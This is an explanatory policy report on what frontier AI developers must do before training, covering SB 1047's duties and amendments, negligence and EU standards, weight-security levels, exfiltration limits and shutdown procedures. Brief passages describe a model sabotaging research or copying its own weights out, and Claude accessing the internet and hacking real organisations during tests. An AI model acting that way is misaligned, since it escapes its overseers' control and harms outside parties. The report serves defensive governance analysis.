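Read literally, subdivision (a) was impossible to comply with, because it required developers to fulfil all eight duties "before beginning to initially train". No one can complete an annual review of a model's changing capabilities before the model has any, or finish keeping a record until five years after the product is withdrawn. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes these as duties "prior to and during training", which is closer to what the drafters must have meant, although the reviews and record-keeping would have continued long after training. In practice, a developer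 could have installed its security, built the shutdown mechanism, published the protocol and appointed the responsible staff before the run. For the remaining duties, it could only have set up an archive and scheduled the first review.

### Duties that waited for a finished model

Subdivision (b) applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. It required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record the tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to it.

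Subdivision (c) then prohibited using or releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The exception for training and evaluation was essential, because otherwise a developer would have needed test results before it could run the tests. It also meant that subdivision (c) did not ban training or keeping a dangerous model. A company whose tests went badly could have stored the weights securely and continued to study or retrain the model. Any limit on making such a model had to come from the duties of reasonable care in subdivision (a).

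The attorney general would have received the protocol before training, but the developer would have had until 30 days after the first use or release to submit the statement describing the outcome of its assessment. The state could have read the protocol months in advance and still learned the outcome too late to prevent a bad release.

### Operators of computing clusters

Section 22604 also placed duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. These duties resemble the "know your customer" checks that banks perform. The operator had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, including the account number or cryptocurrency wallet. It also had to keep a record of the customer's IP addresses and the date and time of each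 access. The operator had to repeat the checks each time the customer returned for another run of that size.

The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. This would have been a useful backup if a developer refused to stop a run or had lost control of it. However, the bill did not specify when an operator should use this power or on whose orders, and unlike a developer, the operator did not have to write down the conditions for a shutdown.

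The attorney general could ask for records of what the operator had done to comply but, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, not for the customer records themselves.

### How the wording changed

Plural's legislation-tracking page *SB 1047* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September 2024. The pre-training duties changed most in June and August.

| | Introduced, 7 February | Assembly version, 20 June | Final version, August |
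|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for a model judged safe before training | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on starting training if an unreasonable risk remained | Yes | No | No |
| Standard for the protocol | Reasonable assurance that the model would lack hazardous capabilities or that safeguards would prevent critical harm | Reasonable assurance against producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |
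| Tests described before training | Specific tests | Specific tests | A testing procedure |
| Official guidance | Follow all of it | Consider it | Consider it |
| Who receives the protocol | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | The public and the attorney general |

The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required every developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A hazardous capability was roughly the ability to enable what the final bill called critical harm. The developer could rely on a forecast that the model would score lower on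 all relevant benchmarks than either a smaller model that plainly lacked such capabilities or a model that already had a determination.

A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new office in the state's Department of Technology, under penalty of perjury. It could then skip the security, shutdown and protocol duties. A developer that couldn't make the determination had to perform those duties, but could try again after training, using real test results. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, places the determination "at the core" of the developer's obligations. By then the bill also excused good-faith errors if the developer reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

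This exemption would have done little for the leading laboratory, which has no better model to compare its new one with. But once the leader had tested its model and found it harmless, a rival planning a weaker one could have claimed the exemption fairly easily.

Industry groups attacked the idea early. In April the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible". Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, then amended it twice. The California Legislature's text of 16 April renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", made it optional, so a developer could go straight to the other duties, and added what became element (E). The California Legislature's text of 5 June softened the test again. The developer no longer had to rule out a hazardous capability, only to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have one,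 which the bill defined as less than full or practical certainty.

That did not satisfy CalChamber, which argued that developers faced a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to test a model to qualify for the exemption but could not train it until they had qualified. This misread the text, since a developer without the exemption could still train the model if it met the other duties. But CalChamber could have made a similar complaint about another clause, which barred developers without an exemption from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained. Those developers would have had to judge the risk of a model that did not yet exist, and a company that judged badly would have broken the law as soon as it started training.

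The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed both provisions in June. It quoted CalChamber's complaint and added that, because the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. The change increased the burden on developers who would have qualified for the exemption and reduced it for everyone else. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the change made the bill more costly without improving safety. That seems fair for a company training a model clearly weaker than one already on the market. But the committee was right about frontier models, because nobody could have justified the exemption for them with any confidence.

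The committee also narrowed the shutdown duty. CalChamber had complained that developers would have to build a shutdown capability into the models themselves, which would make it hard to release them openly. Under the new definition, a developer could build the capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, and the duty no longer covered derivatives outside the developer's control.

The February bill required developers to implement industry best practices and all applicable guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their protocols also had to meet any further criteria the division set, which would have let officials add to the pre-training duties without a new law. The June version only required developers to consider guidance, but the AI company Anthropic wanted a bigger change. In a July letter, it offered to support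 the bill if legislators moved from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement to a deterrence model". The August amendments removed the division from the bill, gave its most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, and required developers to publish their protocols instead of filing them with a regulator.

Wiener said he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals but not all of them, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's AI regulation*. In a second letter that month, Anthropic (2024) still had concerns about parts of the bill but thought the protocols would give companies a real incentive to work out their safeguards by the time their models became dangerous.

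The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and a developer cannot foresee every harm. The new wording required a developer to act as a careful developer would, rather than to be fairly confident about how the model would turn out. That is a more reasonable thing to ask of someone who has not trained the model yet.

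A third August change required developers to detail specific tests before release instead of before training. Calvin's reason was that testing is iterative, so developers may not be able to specify their tests at the outset. This is true, but a company that chooses its tests after seeing the model can choose ones the model will pass. A pass mark published before training is much harder to move. The final bill kept only part of that protection, through the testing procedure in the protocol.

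The Senate had first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, when it still contained the exemption and the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly passed the much softer August version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it on the 29th.

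## When safeguards are adequate

Anyone can check whether a developer has published its protocol or put a senior executive in charge of it, but it takes judgement to decide whether its security is good enough. Before training, the developer has to make that decision about a model that does not yet exist. Lawmakers have tried at least four standards for how much security is enough.

| Standard | Question | Who answers first, and when | Who can step in |
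|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care (SB 1047, vetoed) | Did the developer take the care that a careful developer would have taken? | The developer, before training | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| Appropriate measures (EU data protection law, in force) | Do the measures suit the risk, given the state of the art and the cost? | The organisation that holds the data, for as long as it holds them | A regulator or a court, often after a breach |
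| Acceptable risk (EU code of practice, voluntary) | Does the risk stay within limits that the developer set in advance? | The developer, during development and before release | The Commission's AI Office |
| Benefits above risks (FRONTIER Act, pending) | Do the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk? | A licensed outside assessor, at least every six months | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |

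### Reasonable care

SB 1047 did not define reasonable care. The phrase comes from the law of negligence, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Its best-known explanation is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (2d Cir. 1947), a federal appeals court decision about a sunken barge.

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York after two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. The court had to decide whether the owner should bear part of the loss for leaving the barge unattended.

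Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Tugs were constantly moving barges around the crowded wartime harbour, so the court held that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand never put numbers into his formula, and offered it only to make the idea clearer.

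Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected loss it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better security would cut the yearly chance of someone stealing a model's weights from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If a theft happens, there is a 2 percent chance that it leads to a disaster costing $10 billion. The better security is then worth

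(0.01 − 0.005) × 0.02 × $10 billion = $1 million a year

A developer that could have bought this security for $300,000 a year and didn't was negligent. But if the disaster would cost only $500 million, SB 1047's minimum damage for a critical harm without mass casualties, the same security is worth $50,000 a year, and the developer can reasonably do without it.

Nobody can measure these numbers before training. The chance of theft depends on who will want the weights and how skilled they are. The chance that a theft leads to disaster, and the size of the disaster, depend on what the model will be able to do. If the reduction in the chance of theft, the chance that a theft leads to disaster and the size of the loss could each be ten times higher or lower than in the example, the security could be worth anything from $1,000 to $1 billion a year. A competent expert witness could then defend almost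 any security budget. Since critical harm includes mass casualties, the calculation also requires someone to assign a dollar value to the deaths.

The formula is still of some use at this stage. Some precautions, such as logging every copy of the weights, take so little effort that they are worthwhile under almost any assumptions. A developer can also rank measures against theft without knowing how dangerous the model will be, because the chance and severity of a disaster after a theft are the same whichever measure it chooses. But it cannot work out how many of those measures to adopt.

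### SB 1047's four considerations

In section 22606(b) of the final text, the California Legislature listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive". It did not tell courts to use Hand's formula.

The first was the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol. This criterion suits a pre-training duty because the protocol is written before training, so a judge can assess it without knowing how the model turned out. It also counts against a developer whose protocol promises very little, even if the developer follows it.

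The second was how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed the protocol. This would usually have been the easiest factor to prove. If the protocol allows twelve named people to copy the weights and the log shows that a thirteenth did, the breach can be proved without expert testimony. But judging developers on compliance alone would favor lax rules, since a developer that breaks one of its many strict rules looks worse than a rival that follows a few loose ones. A court would have had to weigh compliance against the quality of the protocol, and the bill did not specify how much either should count.

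The fourth consideration was the quality and rigour of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm. Nobody can measure some of these risks, but a court can still judge the effort a developer put into estimating them. A developer that estimated a 1 percent chance of theft, wrote down its reasons, asked outsiders to criticise them and revisited the figure during training has a decent defence even if the estimate was wrong, while a developer that never made an estimate does not.

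The third, comparison with peers, is the most troublesome. Courts were to consider whether the protocol, as written and as carried out, was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models. Because developers had to publish their protocols, outsiders could have made at least part of this comparison, and a company would have had some reason to do better than its rivals.

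Suppose only five companies make comparably powerful models, and all five let hundreds of employees copy the weights without keeping a log. A thief bribes an employee at one of them. That company's protocol is no worse than the others', so judged only by that comparison, it has done nothing wrong.

Hand had rejected a similar defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strong winds the evening before, and prudent masters who heard it would have taken shelter. The tugs' masters missed it because the only radios on board were their own private sets, which were not working. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had followed normal practice, but the court still held the tugs liable.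 Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

By this reasoning, the company with the unlogged weights should lose. Logging is cheap and available, as radios were in 1932. The words "not conclusive" in SB 1047 would have allowed a court to rule that way.

The precedent is slightly weaker than its reputation, though. One company did supply radios, and Hand relied on this to conclude that it was right and the others too slack. He went further than the case required when he said that some precautions are so imperative that even universal neglect is no excuse. In *Carroll Towing*, he also accepted that custom might properly settle whether an attendant had to stay aboard at night. If every AI developer is careless, a court has no careful one to compare the others with and needs a benchmark from outside the industry,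 perhaps the way banks or defence contractors protect their secrets. SB 1047 would have helped a little by requiring developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from standard-setting bodies, which can be well ahead of what companies usually do.

Outside benchmarks work for judging security, but not for precautions that nobody has invented. No other industry has a proven method for ensuring that a model will still refuse to help with a weapon after someone has tampered with the model, and a court cannot fault a developer for failing to use a method that does not exist. A developer training the most powerful model yet may also have no peers to be compared with, and before training it can only guess which models will be "comparably powerful" to its own.

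### Appropriate to the risk and the state of the art

The phrase "technical and organisational measures" is best known from Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations that handle personal data to use such measures to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". They must take into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of their data processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. SB 1047's security duty combined this approach with the negligence standard by requiring protections that were both "reasonable" and "appropriate in light of the risks".

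The leading case is *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice. According to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a note on the case, it was the court's first judgment specifically about the GDPR's security requirements. Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's revenue agency and published personal data, affecting more than six million people. One of them sued the agency for about €510 because she feared someone would misuse her data.

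The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the law requires organisations to manage the risk, not eliminate it. A judge must first identify the risks, with their likelihood and severity, and then check whether the measures were appropriate to them. The organisation has some discretion, but the judge must examine what it did and how well that worked, not only what it intended to do. An expert's report does not automatically settle the question.

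The first of those stages is much easier for a tax agency than for an AI developer. The agency's database already exists, and everyone knows roughly what a criminal can do with a stolen tax record. Before training, an AI developer can only forecast what a thief could do with its model's weights.

The court also held that when someone sues for damages under the GDPR, the organisation must show that its measures were appropriate. SB 1047 contained no such rule for lawsuits by the attorney general, so the state would presumably have had to prove a lack of reasonable care, as plaintiffs in negligence cases normally do. If the evidence is too thin to show whether a $1 million security system was worth buying, the organisation loses under the European rule and the developer wins under the Californian one.

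The phrase "state of the art" means that the standard rises as techniques improve. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, analyses the same phrase in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that marks exams or helps run a power grid. If a new technique can remove a danger, a provider can no longer treat that danger as an acceptable remaining risk, but it does not have to achieve what is not yet possible.

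Teichmann also connects these rules to the safety engineering principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than Hand's formula. If the security in the earlier example cost $1.5 million a year and prevented $1 million of expected loss, Hand's formula would not require it, but the engineering principle probably would. Article 32 lists cost as one factor but does not specify its weight.

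Teichmann expects technical standards bodies to largely define the state of the art, with scientific literature and official guidance filling the gaps. He also describes the test as what competent peers would do at present. If "competent" means only "typical", an industry of careless companies can again set its own standard.

### Risk limits set in advance

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each developer that signs it to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code sets no single legal test of adequacy.

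For the main risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. A tier for cyberattacks might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and explain why using the tiers this way keeps the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin, because its tests may underestimate the model's abilities, the model may improve after testing, and attackers may get around the safeguards. It may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. If it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must act before continuing.

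This is easier to apply before training than Hand's formula, because it doesn't require numbers the developer lacks. Under the code, the developer can use estimates as rough as "moderate" for a risk or "unlikely" for an event. Criteria written down before training are also harder to change later.

The framework containing the criteria is due within four weeks of the developer notifying the Commission that a model will pass the compute threshold, and at least two weeks before release. The developer must give that notice within two weeks of foreseeing that the model will pass the threshold, so the framework should be ready within six weeks of that point, which may well be before training starts. But the developer only has to complete the full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. During training, it can use lighter tests at points it chooses.

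A weakness of this approach is that each developer sets its own limits on acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models while both following their frameworks. To address this, the code requires the developer to send the AI Office, before release, a detailed justification for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act, so the Office can reject criteria that are too lenient. It is unclear how often it will do so, since the developer will usually know far more about the model than the officials do.

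### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

This resembles Hand's formula but can give a very different answer. Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, while the FRONTIER Act compares the whole benefit of the model with its whole risk, so it requires less safety when the model is more useful. In the security example, the expected loss from theft without the better security is 1 percent of 2 percent of $10 billion, or $2 million a year. If the model brings $1 billion of benefits a year and has no other catastrophic risks, it satisfies the definition even if the developer leaves out the $300,000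 precaution that would have prevented $1 million of that expected loss.

The test can also be stricter than negligence, because a model with few benefits and a serious risk would fail even if its developer had taken every affordable precaution. Whoever applies the test must estimate both the benefits and the risks, and before training these estimates are guesses. The definition does not specify whose benefits count, which seems a serious omission because the company's shareholders may receive much of the gain while the public bears most of the risk.

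Under the bill, the very largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards are adequate, rather than judge this themselves. If the assessor recommends fixes, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The bill does not tie these assessments to the start of a training run. Smaller developers would face only an audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, with no outside assessment of adequacy.

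The bill is less clear about what happens if the assessor finds the safeguards inadequate. It attaches fines to duties such as hiring the assessor, giving it access and replying to its reports, but does not expressly fine a developer for failing the test or declining to make a recommended fix. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. If the safeguards are inadequate but the assessor finds no such risk, the developer might face little more than an embarrassing report.

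### Penalties and injunctions

SB 1047 similarly did not attach a fine to every violation. Its civil penalties for developers applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft of property, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. In those cases, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. For the $167 million run in the earlier example, the maximums would have been about $17 million and $50 million.

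The restriction was one of the August 2024 amendments. Calvin explains it as a response to worries about premature enforcement. A developer that started training without a protocol would probably have owed no penalty as long as nothing went wrong. Poor security carried more legal risk, because if it allowed someone to steal the weights, the state could have argued that the violation had caused a theft of property, even if the thief had not yet used them. The bill had no such restriction for operators of computing clusters, so the state could have fined a cloud company up to $50,000 for failing to keep proper customer records even if no harm resulted.

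According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic recognised that the amendments to the California bill had narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, but was concerned that some remained through audits and the state agency that would set binding rules for auditors.

Some of it also survived through injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The bill listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" separately from the penalties and did not require harm or imminent risk for it. The attorney general could therefore have asked a court to halt a training run until the developer had a protocol in place.

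Such an order could cost more than the fine. At $2 per chip-hour, the 100,000 chips in the example cost $4.8 million a day. If the developer had to keep paying for them while they sat idle, a four-day halt would cost more than the maximum penalty for a first violation, and an eleven-day halt would cost more than the maximum for a second.

An injunction is easiest to obtain when the breach is obvious, such as when a developer has published no protocol or has no means of shutting down the run. The attorney general would have found it much harder to stop a run by arguing that the protocol was inadequate. The judge would have had to decide, perhaps within days and before anyone could test the model, whether the developer's guesses about its dangers were reasonable.

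## Protecting model weights and stopping a training run

A developer has to secure its cluster and build a way to stop a run before training starts, and it can do both without knowing what the model will be able to do. During the run, the training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a thief can take any of them. The earliest are nearly worthless because the weights are still close to random, but an intruder already in the network on the first day can wait for better ones.

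Stopping a run also takes preparation. If an engineer finds a serious problem in the third week of a $167 million run and nobody has decided who may halt it, the run will probably continue while executives debate what to do.

### Attackers and security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. The scale has five security levels (SLs), each defined by the most capable attackers that a developer at that level can probably stop.

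| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The RAND report lists 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal for a national security programme, reproduces the list. The attacks range from guessing passwords and exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff, having a spy apply for a job, and seizing the building with soldiers.

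Companies don't usually announce their security level. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, estimated in the talk *Security* that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have started on SL4, and some were well behind. The estimate was informal and dates from May 2025. Developers have presumably improved since then, but the Task Force is only aiming to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

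Protecting model weights also depends on the cloud companies that run many of the machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, argues that corporate espionage teams could extract the weights of Anthropic's Claude models without much difficulty, though at great risk to their employers' business and reputation. It points to Google and Amazon, which host the models. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because they don't know exactly how Anthropic and its hosts divide access.

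### Layers of defence

In May 2025 Anthropic described protections against non-state attackers, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, two-person approval for some actions, and control over which software runs on staff computers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the Task Force's first draft of a standard, goes much further. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

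Under the draft, the weights stay inside "weight enclaves", sealed sections of a network that has no outside connections. Engineers must test and cryptographically sign every program before it can run there, so nobody can write and try out code inside an enclave. Researchers experiment elsewhere on the network.

Encryption makes stored weights useless to a thief who lacks the key. But chips have to compute with unencrypted weights, so the weights are exposed whenever the model is training or running. The draft therefore calls for chips that decrypt the weights only internally, hide them from the rest of the computer, and resist physical tampering. Current chips don't meet all these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on the computer's main processor to help isolate its memory.

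Controlling the exits is a cruder defence, and for very large models it may be the best one. Suppose the example model has one trillion weights and stores each in two bytes, for a total of 2 terabytes. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in under half an hour. If the hardware lets only 1 megabyte per second out of the enclave, copying takes

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 2 × 10^6 seconds

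or about 23 days. The same limit leaves room for roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second, which is plenty for many kinds of research. A thief who compressed the weights to half a byte each would still need almost six days, during which someone might notice.

This cap would be a problem for a developer that trains one model across several data centres, because the sites must keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model. Under the draft, each enclave stays within one facility and larger transfers go by encrypted disk. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make distributed training infeasible.

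The remaining layers deal with people. The enclaves sit in shielded rooms without wireless devices, and two vetted employees must be present at all times. Vetting and monitoring are stricter for staff with more access to the weights. It is an open question whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to find a foreign spy without the government's help.

A model might also act as an insider by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. The draft says many of the same defences should help, but leaves specific measures for later versions. California's SB 1047 also covered this possibility by listing the "escape" of weights, alongside theft, as a safety incident for developers to report.

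### What SL5 would cost

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and need government support. In 2025, no facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a capable state that made stealing it a priority. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run models but do not pre-train them, so training runs would be among the last activities to get this level of protection.

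The loss of speed may put developers off even more. Thiergart warned that government-style secrecy, in which staff know only their own part of the work, would make companies prohibitively unproductive. Security clearances take too long, many of the engineers are not American citizens, and few of them want to move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart also left open whether a company at SL5 could keep running its models for customers.

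Companies also have weak incentives to pay these costs. As Nevo points out, they bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model, and a company that invests heavily in security while its rivals don't will fall behind.

These costs and delays limit what a pre-training duty can demand. Secure buildings and chips take years to develop, so a developer that first considers SL5 when planning its next run is too late. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which requires doing the slow work beforehand. Until that work was done, a court applying SB 1047's standard of reasonable protections could have expected strong defences against criminals and insiders, but could hardly have faulted a developer for failing to keep out the world's best-resourced state.

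### Two tests in October 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in one of its conference rooms. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere showed an OpenAI engineer nearby about six times that month, although he was not authorized to enter the room. The company then installed a camera, which the FBI says recorded him checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and he first appeared in court four days later. OpenAI has seen no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

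RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of the techniques that make models better. A microphone could pick up such an idea, but not 2 terabytes of weights. Many of these secrets exist before training, since a developer has to choose its methods before using them. SB 1047's security duty covered the model and its derivatives, so a developer could have complied fully and still let these secrets leak.

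The case is weak evidence about OpenAI's weight security in either direction, because nobody has alleged that the engineer tried to reach the weights. It does show that the company could trace a recorder to a suspect within days of finding it, and that an employee without access to a room may still be able to walk into it.

The other incident was a more direct test. On 26 October the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, as part of a programme that lets outsiders look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the agents got in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached its source code or weights.

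According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic also says that Cathedral had already spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the headline figure of 12 hours leaves out those failed attempts.

The weakness in vendor software was still serious. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post* and concluded that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic had also had a warning. In April it investigated a report that outsiders had used a contractor system to access Mythos, a model it had not generally released, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*.

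Cathedral's failure to reach the weights is only mildly reassuring, because Cathedral was a startup a few months old, was working under bug bounty rules, and says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which implies that the monitoring missed the rest. A proper test of weight security would give skilled attackers an employee's login and tell them to take the weights. Nevo proposes that American intelligence agencies and military hackers run roughly this kind of exercise every three months.

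### How to stop a run

A full shutdown has to stop the training run, any checkpoints that staff are testing or using, and, after release, the copies that serve customers. It does not require deleting the weights, so they still need protection afterward. If a thief already has a copy, stopping the run only prevents them from stealing a better one.

Halting a run is technically routine, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some part is always failing. In a planned halt, the control software lets the chips finish their current step and then saves a full checkpoint, which contains the weights, the position in the training data, and the running averages used to calculate adjustments to each weight. The checkpoint is often several times larger than the weights alone. To resume, the developer loads it back onto the chips and continues from the same place in the data. In an emergency, staff can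 kill the run immediately and lose only the work since the last checkpoint.

If the problem is in the model itself, the developer may need a checkpoint from further back. For instance, if someone slipped poisoned examples into the training data, the developer would need a checkpoint from before the model saw them. Thiergart and colleagues say no current method can reliably detect such examples.

The 100,000 chips in the earlier example cost $200,000 an hour. Suppose the software saves a checkpoint every hour, and a false alarm leads staff to stop the run and investigate for six hours. The idle chips cost $1.2 million, and the run loses about half an hour of work on average, which costs another $100,000 to repeat. Restarting from a week-old checkpoint would mean repeating about $34 million of training.

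These sums are small compared with the harms in question. By Learned Hand's reasoning, a one-day halt costing $4.8 million is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster, or a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a $500 million one. On these figures, a developer could tolerate quite a few false alarms. The lead that a halt gives competitors is harder to price, as is the risk that repeated false alarms will lead staff to ignore a real one. After release, a false alarm would also cut off customers.

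SB 1047 did not specify who inside the company could order a shutdown. A sensible arrangement would let any engineer on duty pause a run but require senior approval to restart it. Requiring two people to approve a pause, as the draft standard does for operations on the weights, would be a mistake. The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on advises organisations to consider the risks of two-person approval when safety depends on an immediate response. The stop mechanism also should not depend on the model or on any AI agents that manage the cluster.

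Noticing a problem may take much longer than stopping it. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, found signs that Claude may have accessed the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. Its models had hacked real organisations in three incidents. The earliest was in April, but Anthropic didn't stop the tests for another three months because nobody knew there was a reason to. A training run is presumably harder to stop than these tests were.

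### The dispute over open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop the copies that other people run. It also can't build in a reliable off switch, because anyone who has the files can edit them. Open-weight developers therefore had good reason to worry about the shutdown duty in early versions of SB 1047, until the June amendments limited it to copies that the developer controls.

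The final text resolved the critics' objection to the shutdown duty, but they still had grounds to fear that the bill as a whole would discourage open releases. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model's derivatives from posing unreasonable risks. If it published the weights, it could not count the ability to switch the model off as one of its safeguards, as it could if it offered the model only through a website. A cautious lawyer might well have advised against publishing, even though the bill did not forbid it.

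This would have deterred some useful releases, but it would probably have had the most effect on models whose developers couldn't rule out critical harm. Those developers have good reason to hesitate, because published weights can't be recalled. A developer could also have offered the model through its own servers for a few months and published the weights only if nothing went wrong.

The argument has since shifted to models from China, and some American officials are reportedly considering banning US companies from using them. Some people have accused Anthropic of wanting a general ban on open-weight models. The company replied in 2026 that it had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

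A developer can't know before training whether its model will have dangerous capabilities. Even if it plans to publish the weights, it needs to protect them as carefully as those of a closed model until it has finished testing, because it may decide not to publish them.

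## Forecasting a model's dangers and filtering its training data

A developer planning a training run has no finished model to test, so it has to rely on its previous model's results, small trial models, formulas that predict how well the new model will learn, and scheduled tests of partly trained copies. It can also influence what the model learns by removing dangerous material from the training data.

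### Substitutes for a test

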